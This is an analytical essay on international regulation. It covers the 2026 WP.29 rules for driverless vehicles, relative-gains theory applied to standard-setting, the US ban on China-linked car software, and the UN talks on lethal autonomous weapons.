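If the company next wants to sell its van in the United States, it must itself certify that the van meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. No authority approves vehicles before sale, but NHTSA investigates afterwards and can require recalls. This system is called self-certification. The European system, in which an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, is called type approval.

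The two systems need differently written rules. An approval authority can use a phrase like "competent and careful" because an official will decide whether a particular vehicle satisfies it. A manufacturer that certifies its own vehicles must be able to tell from the standard whether they comply, so US law requires federal standards to be objective. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that a safety case could not be part of such a standard, because it consists of documents and arguments rather than measurements of a vehicle. The Alliance suggested that NHTSA put any safety case requirement in a separate regulation on paperwork and reporting.

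WP.29 dealt with this by writing two parallel sets of technical requirements. Paragraph 7.3.1.3 of the UN regulation, on safety cases, corresponds to paragraph 5.3.1.3 of the global one, and the drafting group often discussed the two together. The regulations differ mainly in who decides. Under the UN regulation, a type approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the global regulation, a country can choose another assessor, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, and official tests of the vehicle are optional. In May, the drafters were still removing a stray reference to an "approval authority" from the global text.

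The two texts therefore let countries agree on what evidence a manufacturer should produce while each keeps its own way of judging it. In the vehicle matrix, X and Y had to choose between rule A and rule B. The delegates found an option that the matrix leaves out, but it brings a smaller common gain. The van company can reuse much of its safety case in America, but its European approval has no legal effect there. The carmakers' association hoped that the new rules might one day lead to some reciprocity between the two groups of countries.

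The compromise leaned slightly towards the EU. The EU's 2022 ADS rules already required a safety management system and documents showing that the driving system was free from unreasonable risk, so European officials knew the approach well. The American carmakers saw the draft's review of safety cases before deployment as a foreign procedure. They called it "fundamentally a type-approval mechanism" and said that NHTSA had neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to carry it out.

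They could recommend a yes vote anyway because the vote committed the United States to little. A country may adopt only parts of a global technical regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot adopt it. Sidley's lawyers wrote that the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the UN text into American regulations. In March, three months before the vote, NHTSA announced that it would develop its own performance requirements for ADS. American support is good evidence that the government saw some benefit in a shared method, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a European official's approval of a van for use on American streets.

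### A standard without a number

Consumer Reports and the carmakers' association both told NHTSA that comparing a driverless vehicle with a human driver requires objective criteria. The result of the comparison depends heavily on those criteria, as a simple calculation shows.

A child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a driverless van travelling at 50 km/h. The van takes 0.8 seconds to start braking, slows at 7 metres per second squared, and hits the child at about 30 km/h. Of two human drivers who might both pass for competent and careful, one could do worse than the van and the other better. The first, also travelling at 50 km/h, might need a full second to react and would hit the child at about 37 km/h. The second would have seen the row of parked cars and slowed to 30 km/h beforehand. With the same one-second reaction time and the same brakes, that driver would stop after about 13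 metres, before reaching the child.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that largely leaves manufacturers to interpret the term "competent and careful driver". They would explain their interpretation, and no approach would be preferred over another. Two companies could therefore compare their systems with different drivers and both meet the standard. The guidance was still a draft when WP.29 voted, so governments adopted the standard before they had agreed on how to interpret it.

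A Scottish Law Commission report on automated vehicles discusses three other possible safety standards: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, and as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident. Some of the people consulted thought all three were too low. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones. Most of them had probably not considered what a stricter standard would cost, or how many crashes human drivers might cause if it delayed automated vehicles.

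A numerical threshold would also have problems. A maximum crash rate that suits motorways would be wrong for city streets, and no company can drive 300 million km before its first sale. After a major software update, it would be unclear how much of the old record still counted. NHTSA has acknowledged that the necessary "data, methods, and metrics" do not yet exist. The carmakers' association wanted regulators to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is not a numerical standard either. It might be better to write numerical models for a few common dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, as Regulation 157 did for cars that cut in. The safety case would then cover everything else.

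The association also objected to the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause" a collision. It argued that no manufacturer can promise this, because sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The drafters plainly accepted that the vans might hit something, since the draft also tells manufacturers that the system should reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions, though the requirement does seem impossible to satisfy when read alone. Much depends on how "cause" is interpreted, and American courts might read it less favorably to manufacturers than an approval authority would. The association worried that plaintiffs could obtain a company's safety documents and use them against it.

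### Relying on the manufacturer's evidence

The company that wants to sell a driverless vehicle also designs most of the tests, runs them and writes the safety case, the argument that the results are good enough. Consumer Reports supported safety cases but feared that in the United States they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", since no authority has to approve a vehicle before sale. It asked NHTSA to require an independent assessment by the agency or outside experts.

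The carmakers opposed review before deployment. They argued that it would delay technology that could save lives, and that no country has the expertise to assess safety cases as thoroughly as the draft envisages. If no country has that expertise, that is a reason to worry about the whole approach, including in Europe, because an authority whose staff cannot follow a safety case will tend to accept it. The association proposed that NHTSA instead examine documents, audit companies and concentrate on vehicles already in use. That would be cheaper, but NHTSA would find some faults only after they had hurt someone.

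In countries with type approval, supporters of the rules can fairly reply to Consumer Reports that the authority can refuse approval, ask for more tests or run its own. They can also point out that a company that hides a weakness in its van risks exposure once it has to report crashes on the road. This reply is much weaker in the United States, where companies have no duty under the global regulation to submit a safety case unless NHTSA decides to require one.

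### What the drafters postponed

The van company will probably employ people who watch the vans from a control room and help when one gets stuck, perhaps by confirming that it may drive around a fallen tree. The new rules leave detailed provisions on this remote assistance for later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's May 2026 list of future work included it among the subjects that the original texts had not addressed. Yet a British proposal for the guidance would let manufacturers use remote intervention to respond to police instructions. A van could therefore depend on a remote worker to comply before common rules exist on how many vans that person may supervise or what happens if the connection fails. Consumer Reports wanted crash reports to state whether anyone had been assisting remotely.

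The group also postponed a review of the mutual recognition provisions, which could prove more contentious. Manufacturers have a reason to apply wherever approval is quickest, which makes lenient approvals a bigger worry for everyone else. If a test has a numerical pass mark, a second authority could repeat it and show that the first had been too lenient, but if approval rests on a safety case, the two may simply disagree about whether it is convincing.

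Delegates can reasonably answer that a rule that waited for all of this would have come too late, since driverless cars were already carrying passengers in several cities. The drafting group has also asked for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But postponement made it easier to agree in June, and some of the hardest bargaining may come when countries must decide whether to trust approvals they would not have granted themselves.

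## Relative gains and rivalry over vehicle rules

The vehicle matrix assumes that each market cares only about its own payoff. Y should then accept rule A, which gives it 3 instead of 1, even though X gets 4. But a government that sees X as a rival may care a great deal that X gets more. Political scientists distinguish between a state's absolute gains, which are what it gains itself, and its relative gains, which are what it gains compared with a rival.

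### Subtracting the rival's payoff

Joseph Grieco made the best-known case for the importance of relative gains in a 1988 article, *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each depends for its security on how strong it is compared with the others. Grieco concluded that a state will turn down an agreement if its partners would gain more from it, even if the state itself would gain a lot. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula that Grieco proposed for a state's utility:

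$$U = V - g\,(W - V)$$

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and g measures how much the state minds the gap. Grieco thought that g was above zero even between allies. Dividing the formula by 1 + g changes the units but not the ranking of outcomes, and gives a simpler version:

$$U = V - kW, \quad \text{where } k = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

The state now values its own payoff minus k times its rival's. Y's utility is 3 − 4k if X and Y adopt rule A, and 1 − k if they fail to agree. Y therefore prefers no agreement once k exceeds 2/3, which corresponds to a g of 2. X would refuse rule B above the same threshold. The table shows how Y ranks the possible results as k rises.

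| k | Rule A | Even chance of rule A or B | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1 only the difference between the payoffs counts, so any gain for X is an equal loss for Y and the game is zero-sum. In Grieco's version, the game approaches zero-sum only as g grows without bound and the state's concern for its own absolute payoff becomes negligible.

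The third column shows that at every k below 1, Y prefers an even chance of either rule to no agreement, because on average neither side gains more than the other. In real negotiations, governments can get much the same result by adopting X's rule for brakes and Y's for lights. A strong concern with relative gains therefore rules out lopsided agreements, but it rules out all agreements only in the extreme case where k is 1.

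Lieshout found two faults in Grieco's argument. First, Grieco ignored what happens without an agreement. A state may resent that its ally will gain more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. (The comparison with 1 − k above takes account of this.) Second, Lieshout showed that the formula and Grieco's verbal claim can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a state expects 25 from an agreement and its partner expects 60. The verbal claim implies that the state will refuse, since its partner gains more. But if g is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, a positive result, so the state should accept.

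### The number of rivals and the use of force

WP.29 has many more than two members, which weakens the relative-gains argument. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concluded that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among several. They also matter less if the original problem was not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the vehicle matrix is not one.

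A small extension of the matrix shows why numbers help. Suppose there are n markets and Y compares itself with the average of the others. X and Y adopt rule A, while every other market keeps its own rule and gets 1. Y is better off with the agreement as long as

$$k < \frac{2(n-1)}{3}$$

With two markets the limit is 2/3, as before. With three it is 4/3, so Y accepts even if it cares only about its relative position. Y falls one point behind X but moves two points ahead of the third market. Refusing is also risky, because X might make the deal with the third market instead.

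The extension assumes that Y is equally concerned about every rival. If Y is concerned only about X, the limit goes back to 2/3 however many other markets there are. Grieco, Powell and Snidal disagreed about assumptions of this sort in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's model avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows. Snidal had already allowed that relative gains might shape who cooperates with whom when a few states matter most. The car industry may be such a case, since American politicians worry far more about Chinese carmakers than about Japanese ones.

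Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, treated the concern with relative gains, k, as a result of the constraints that states face, above all whether a rival could turn its gains into force. A state can safely let its rival gain more if war would be too damaging to be worth starting, but the same agreement is dangerous if the rival could use its extra gain to attack later. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws the same lesson, that the old debate mistook effects for causes. *Motivations for Choice* provides some evidence from individuals. It found that people's concern with relative gains varied with their beliefs, the opponent and the situation, and that they often aimed for an equal outcome instead.

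The blog post also defends a more radical view, drawn from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains are relative. On this view, states bargain over divisible goods, so a bigger share for one is a smaller share for the other. That is true of the choice between rule A and rule B, where X's gain is Y's loss, but not of the move from no agreement to either rule, which raises both payoffs.

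Powell's condition gives a way to predict which vehicle rules will cause trouble. In a war, a rival could easily use the ability to stop a million cars remotely or to collect video of every street near a naval base, but not the money it saves on brake tests.

### Who pays to switch

Under rule A, Y gains less than X because Y's manufacturers have to redesign their cars, retrain their engineers and repeat their tests. Setting a standard can therefore be a way to raise competitors' costs, even if everyone benefits from the standard.

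Electrical plugs are an extreme case. Büthe and Mattli (2010) write in *Standards for global markets* that some countries' designs are less safe than they could be, and that the differences obstruct trade. But a common plug would require hundreds of millions of adapters and, eventually, new sockets in every building in many countries, so no country wants to be the one that changes.

Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, used a coordination game much like the vehicle matrix to study who ends up in the position of X. Krasner had concluded from the disputes over radio and satellites that the more powerful state does. Yet the United States and Europe were about equally powerful, and American firms were much less happy with international standards than European firms were. In a survey from 2001 and 2002, 93% of European respondents but only 52% of Americans agreed that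 standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level.

Büthe and Mattli attributed the difference to domestic institutions. A typical European country has one national standards body, which passes on news of international proposals early and works out a single national position. The United States has several hundred standards organisations, which compete with one another and treat such news as a benefit for their paying members. European firms therefore tend to learn of proposals sooner and present a common position. European and American firms both rated early involvement as the most important reason for success, and first drafts were already closer to European firms' existing practices. The advantage was largely accidental, since these national systems took shape long before international standards became important.

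The survey had 1,385 responses but covered chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel, not cars. It was also about private standards bodies, whereas governments vote in WP.29. Still, the ADS talks followed a similar pattern, since the EU already had its own rules and the common text leaned towards them.

A government can also use a standard to keep competitors out altogether. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association, at the request of the country's young ski industry, adopted a design standard that no foreign manufacturer met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. This precedent is relevant to China's national ADS rule, which adds more detailed provisions to the global draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate told WP.29's working party in January 2026 that the rule followed the country's own regulatory system and that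 more work was needed.

The extra provisions might reflect real differences, such as the number of electric scooters on Chinese roads, or they might favour companies that have tested mainly in China. The wording of the rule alone may not show which explanation is right. A better test would be to count how many Chinese and foreign driving systems already met each extra provision when regulators drafted it. If most Chinese systems met it, most foreign ones didn't, and nobody could name a danger that it addressed, the comparison with the skis would be fair.

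Rules can also differ for years without much rivalry. American and European regulators took part in the 2004 agreement on a common crash-test dummy for side impacts, but they still required different dummies when Büthe and Mattli wrote six years later, so manufacturers had to test twice. In a joint statement of August 2025, the United States and the EU said that they intended to accept each other's vehicle standards. Unlike a common rule, this would not require either side's manufacturers to switch, because X would let in cars built to rule B and Y would let in cars built to rule A. But each regulator would have to admit cars that its own rules would have kept off the road. The statement did not itself change what manufacturers have to do.

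### The American ban on Chinese car software

On 14 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Department of Commerce issued its connected-vehicle rule. It covers two things: the equipment through which a car communicates with the outside world, such as its cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, and the software of its automated driving system. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) sets out three prohibitions:

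- From model year 2027, nobody may import or sell a car whose communication or driving software has a sufficient link to China or Russia.
- From model year 2030, the same applies to imports of communication hardware. For parts without a model year, the date is 1 January 2029.
- From model year 2027, manufacturers with a sufficient link to either country may not sell new cars containing any of this technology, even if they build the cars in the United States.

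The rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The department planned a separate rule for trucks and buses. Companies can ask for permission to make a sale the rule would otherwise forbid.

The Trump administration has kept the rule and enforced it. On 25 June, one day after WP.29 adopted the ADS rules with American support, Popa (2026) reported in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* that the department had refused permission to Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by the Chinese group Geely. Polestar has to stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*). Volvo, which also belongs to Geely, may continue, according to an InsideEVs headline.

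Ford also had to ask for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which had been sold in the United States for years, because it develops the car's software in the United States but installs it in China, as AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports. Ford expected to start importing the 2027 model in January. Ma (2026), in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, presents the case as proof that the United States is hurting its own carmakers. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Ford confirmed the request. On 1 December, Bea (2026), in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, still listed Ford among the companies that had applied.

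Congress may go further. A Senate committee approved the Connected Vehicle Security Act on 22 July, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, notes that the bill's limits on Chinese ownership could affect carmakers based elsewhere. On 2 December, members of both parties and both chambers announced an agreement on the text. The bans would start to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026), and last until at least 2042, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*. The Commerce Department could then extend them five years at a time. The bill had not yet become law, and the House was due to vote the week after the announcement under a procedure that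 requires a two-thirds majority.

### Is the ban about relative gains?

The ban appears to fit Grieco's theory, since the United States is giving up cheap, advanced cars and causing problems for one of its own manufacturers to hold back a rival. But two other motives could produce the same policy, and neither requires a government to care about its rival's payoff. Officials may fear spying and sabotage, which would harm the United States even if China gained nothing. Or they may want to protect American car jobs from any competitor.

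The bill's sponsors combine economic and security arguments. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar accuses China of trying to dominate the world car market and calls Chinese-made cars "rolling data collection devices". His colleague Debbie Dingell talks mainly about workers and subsidies.

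What the policy covers is better evidence of its aims than what its supporters say. The rule would be badly designed if its only aim were to save jobs, because it puts no limit on cars from Japan, South Korea or Germany, and it stops sales of the Polestar 3, which Polestar builds in South Carolina. Fear of sabotage better explains why Russia, which sells hardly any cars in America, is on the list, why the rule covers modems but not seats or batteries, and why it matters where Ford installs its software. The bill is harder to explain this way, because it adds limits on ownership and has the support of the car workers' union and the suppliers' association. Saving jobs and holding China back are probably both part of its purpose.

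The U.S. government doesn't have a single k (sensitivity to relative gains) either. President Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States, Stumpf notes, which makes sense if the aim is factories and jobs. But most of the bill's supporters in Congress want to keep those companies out no matter where they build the cars.

Powell's account fits the combination of policies better than a fixed dislike of Chinese gains does. A government that was highly sensitive to relative gains (a high k) in all its dealings with China would have resisted common ADS rules that Chinese exporters could use worldwide, but the United States supported them. It objected where a gain for China might become a means of coercion, because whoever controls a car's connection and driving software might be able to track the car or switch it off. However, this explanation was fitted after the fact,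 and an analyst could link almost any technology to military use.

The ban may even have made it easier to support the ADS rules. The global technical regulation gives no foreign company a right to sell cars in America, and the connected-vehicle rule keeps Chinese driving software out however safe it is. American officials could therefore share a method of proving safety without giving Chinese carmakers access to American buyers. If agreeing to a common safety rule had also meant granting market access, the vote in June might have been much harder.

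### Market share and data

Moolenaar pointed to Europe as a warning. Stumpf reports that Chinese brands had 14.6% of the European car market in September 2026, up from 10.7% in the second quarter, though comparing one month with a whole quarter may exaggerate the rise. Competition for market share is constant-sum because shares add up to 100%, so every point that Chinese brands gain is one that other brands lose. The car trade as a whole is not constant-sum, because buyers get cheaper or better cars and the total number sold can grow. A government that looks only at market share therefore overlooks the benefits to its own drivers.

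The EU has mostly tried to make Chinese cars more expensive instead of banning them. In October 2024 it imposed extra duties of up to 35.3% on electric cars made in China, arguing that Chinese subsidies were unfair. A tariff responds to a gap in gains more precisely than a ban, because Europeans can still buy the cars and the EU collects some of the money. But tariffs do nothing about spying. To address that, the European Commission proposed a cybersecurity law in January 2026 that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including connected and automated vehicles. Meanwhile, the EU was preparing to vote for the ADS rules.

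China had similar fears about foreign cars and acted on them earlier. Its 2021 provisions on automotive data require companies to store "important data" in China and to pass a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The category includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, and information about traffic near military sites. An American or German company testing driverless cars in Shanghai records such material continuously.

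These restrictions can reduce the gains from a common safety rule. Suppose a driverless car in China brakes too late for a child on a scooter. Under a shared reporting rule, the manufacturer could count the crash the same way everywhere. But if its engineers work in Munich, they may have to wait for permission to see the video that would show why the car braked late. The manufacturer could set up a second team in China, as large companies do, but this would bring back some of the duplicated cost that the common rule was meant to remove. Similarly, an American ban on Chinese driving software prevents American regulators from learning anything about that software from their own roads.

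Governments can agree on how safe a car must be while competing over who may sell it and who holds its data. Agreeing on safety has been easier partly because the ADS rules avoid those other questions. GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafting group postponed both connectivity and remote assistance. The two are hard to separate because a remote worker needs a connection to a stuck van to help it. Once delegates write common rules for that connection, they will have to decide whether staff in a control room in one country may give instructions to vehicles in another.

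## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Much like the delegates who wrote the vehicle rules, diplomats working on LAWS made agreement easier by postponing the most divisive subjects. For years they discussed what an agreement might contain without settling whether it would be binding. In September 2026 they adopted a text to which no government objected, and in November they had to decide its purpose.

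### From informal meetings to a draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members held informal expert meetings on LAWS in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up the GGE, which first met in 2017. The GGE's best-known early result is a list of 11 guiding principles, which states endorsed in 2019. They affirmed that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that protects civilians and limits how armies may fight, applies fully to LAWS, and that people remain responsible for using them. They also warned against holding back peaceful technology and against describing machines as if they were human. The principles were easy to accept because they did not require any government to change its weapons or plans.

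It was harder to turn them into rules. In 2021 the CCW's review conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as United Nations (2022) records. After one round of talks, Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* complained that the two governments had objected even to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion. (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, and it campaigns for a treaty.)

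In 2023 states got around the problem by asking for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch diplomat calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Austria could treat the elements as the outline of a treaty, and Russia as a list of ideas.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, then wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegates commented on it. The delegates met formally for 30 days over three years, according to the transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The December 2025 version of the draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) opens with a warning that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. Any government could therefore reopen a paragraph on the last day, even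 one that everybody had provisionally accepted.

Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubted that the group would reach consensus and thought that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The group did reach consensus, but Liu was right about the negotiations.

### Which weapons count

A wide definition of LAWS would cover weapons that many armed forces already own, while a narrow one would miss much of what they plan to build. The GGE argued about the definition until its last evening, as Stein's account of collaboration problems would predict.

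One dispute was over the word "lethal". A drone that finds and destroys an unstaffed radar station by itself kills nobody, so an instrument on lethal weapons might not cover it, even though the drone would have behaved the same way with technicians inside. Some states insisted on the word in September 2025, and it stayed, although Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* objected that the result would leave other autonomous weapons completely unregulated.

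On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out his understanding of the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. In his reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered definitions based on those two criteria but adopted none.

He also explained that the definition excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. The definition still covers a system if they have chosen only a category, such as tanks, and left the system to decide which objects to attack.

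Three weapons show how this works:

1. A drone swarm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. People chose the area and AI identified the targets in it. The swarm is a LAWS, because nobody had picked out those particular soldiers.
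2. A salvo of anti-tank missiles. Officers watch a column of six tanks on video and fire six missiles, which divide the tanks among themselves in flight. The officers determined the group, so the exception seems to apply. But suppose the same missiles can also search an area for any tank they find. On the chair's reading they might then be LAWS however the officers use them. The exception depends on how people use a weapon and the rest of the definition on what the weapon can do, and it is hard to apply both at once.
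3. A ship's defensive gun. Navies have long used radar-guided guns that can fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. A gun that could hit only missiles, which have no crew, would probably not be lethal in the required sense. Most could also hit a piloted aircraft, though, and since the main function is irrelevant, such a gun is probably a LAWS.

A weapon that meets the definition comes under the rest of the text, which sets out how states should develop and use LAWS, but meeting the definition does not make it illegal. The definition is provisional, and the chair's explanation is a statement in the record, not part of the text. Ireland and Colombia have since treated that explanation as part of what states agreed, but a government that dislikes the capability test may not.

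### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest

Many supporters of a treaty do not want to ban every autonomous weapon. In August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions, but not a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press article *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). Diplomats call this combination the two-tier approach. An instrument would prohibit the most dangerous systems and restrict how armed forces use the others, for example by limiting the area, duration or types of target.

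The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable. It would therefore ban the Bakhmut swarm but could allow the anti-tank missiles and the ship's gun within limits.

Delegates disagreed about how much of the two-tier approach survived in the September report. At the preparatory meeting, France said that the report confirmed the approach and Spain said that all delegations had come to welcome it, but Cuba listed it among the things the text failed to reflect. Brazil's explanation, which helps to reconcile these views, was that the text still contained prohibitions but late changes had diluted them. Brazil added that the text did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The ICRC similarly found that the report mostly restated general principles of IHL instead of giving specific guidance to those who develop and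 use the weapons.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the area chosen for the swarm that "we know everything will be dead". Such an attack would be lawful under existing IHL only if everything in the area were a lawful target. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are not lawful targets. A treaty that only repeated this rule would leave each army to decide whether its drones were good enough at recognising a surrender. It could still be useful, because governments could no longer argue that the rule did not apply to autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the need to judge whether the software could recognise a surrender.

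### Control and judgement

Since 2013 campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force. American military policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that predates the CCW talks. A commander who concludes from a map that a field is free of civilians and launches a swarm of drones has used judgement, but it is less clear that the commander has control if nobody can call them back when a farmer appears.

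Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the rolling text combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which was meant to ensure that LAWS comply with IHL. It makes sense to let the amount of control vary, since a commander needs more of it in a city than on the open sea. The weakness is that each government would decide for itself what the context required.

The final wording is "control and human judgement". Because "human" comes after "control", it describes only the judgement, and a lawyer might argue that software could provide the control. The ICRC read the phrase more favourably and welcomed the statement that armed forces must retain both. Italy noted that people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Türkiye put on record that the phrase added nothing to existing IHL and did not require constant direct control at every stage.

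Russia, which had once objected to making human control a central topic, told the preparatory meeting that such control was an important means of complying with international humanitarian law, but it wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. By 2026 no major military power was defending weapons without any human control, and states instead disagreed over who should decide how much control is enough.

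### What the September report contains and what it lost

In den Bosch described the report's elements to the preparatory meeting. They begin with the definition and affirm that IHL applies to LAWS. They then require control and human judgement, and list measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The last elements concern responsibility and accountability, which states may not transfer to a machine.

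Ireland said that the chair's draft of 5 June had been stronger. Several delegations and press reports identify what disappeared between June and September:

- A requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable and traceable. (A system is traceable if investigators can later reconstruct why it attacked.)
- Legal reviews of weapons after their makers or users modify them.
- Human authorisation for material changes to a weapon's mission or targets.
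- Human review of the targets that AI had identified, before an attack.
- References to ethics.

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. The UN had switched off its cameras, and observers had left the room. Each of their delegations included about ten legal experts, nearly double the number sent by many other countries. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

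The United States described the same gaps as unfinished work. Its delegate said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modified weapons. Norway's position gives this explanation some support, since Norway wanted treaty negotiations but also said that several measures had not reached "sufficient maturity". The explanation is less convincing for predictability and reliability, which Brazil said had been in every previous version of the text.

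The vocabulary also caused difficulty. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate pointed out in the final session that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings. For example, a neural network might correctly identify tanks in 98 out of 100 pictures in repeated tests, without anyone knowing which features of the pictures it relies on. Its success rate would be predictable even though its individual decisions were hard to explain. The delegate proposed requiring enough of both qualities to inform the judgement of the person using the weapon. Norway later regretted that no such requirement had survived.

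The lack of a review for modified weapons may matter more than it seems, because software changes often. If engineers retrained a drone's network in November to recognise vehicles under snow, and it then sometimes mistook ambulances for army trucks, a legal review from the summer would not reveal the problem. The ADS rules require a manufacturer to work out which tests to repeat after such a change, but the GGE could not agree on an equivalent rule for weapons.

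The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the Dutch foreign minister had announced a consensus among 128 states. Türkiye had qualified its consent, accepting the word "must" on the understanding that it referred to obligations each state already had. It also said the report should not become the basis for a binding instrument or require anyone to share source code or training data.

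### Why governments wanted different mandates

At the preparatory meeting, Russia and the United States gave different reasons for opposing a treaty, although most accounts group them together. Russia argued that international humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI and that nobody had made a convincing case for additional restrictions. It also claimed that lethal autonomous weapons systems had large humanitarian advantages, and concluded that the Group of Governmental Experts should remain a place for discussion.

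The United States said that states still had to work out how the rules of IHL apply to LAWS and what measures would help armed forces comply. It asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year and subgroups on particular legal or technical subjects. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply IHL to these weapons.

Russia's argument implies that a treaty is unnecessary, while the American argument implies that an instrument might be useful but that nobody can write a good one yet. Austria answered Russia's argument by saying that without a common text, every country would develop its own interpretation of the law. Norway responded to the American argument with a precedent from the early 2000s, when CCW members negotiated on unexploded and abandoned munitions while technical experts met alongside them. It thought states could settle the open questions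 about LAWS in the same way.

A government that only wanted delay could also ask for more time, but it would have little reason to ask for more meetings, and the American request was specific. Panama, which wanted a treaty, instead proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if states merely renewed the old mandate. It said that repeating the same discussions was not worth the cost.

China said very little. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept, without saying whether this should include negotiations. In an earlier working paper, from 2022, China distinguished acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons and described the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways that people did not expect. Few armies would want a weapon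 with all these features, so a ban on them would restrict China little. China's position still differs from Russia's, which rejects any new prohibition.

India wanted any rules to protect research and peaceful uses and to avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, and it wanted the group to have enough time to deliberate further. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities", which suggests it did not expect one rule to suit them all. Israel gave fewer reasons. It welcomed the report, stressed that the text did not prejudge the nature of any recommendations, and offered to continue the discussion. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) nevertheless groups Israel with Russia and the United States as resisting binding controls.

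The United Kingdom wanted to preserve the consensus reached in September and find a mandate with broad support, but did not say whether the result should be binding. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would not insist on one. Ukraine, where both sides in the war use large numbers of drones, did not speak in this debate.

Singapore gave the clearest argument for moving slowly. It hoped for binding rules eventually, but thought a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing lethal autonomous weapons. This is a serious objection to a treaty among only the states willing to join, but a weaker objection to starting negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the most capable states would take part and could still refuse to join a protocol at the end.

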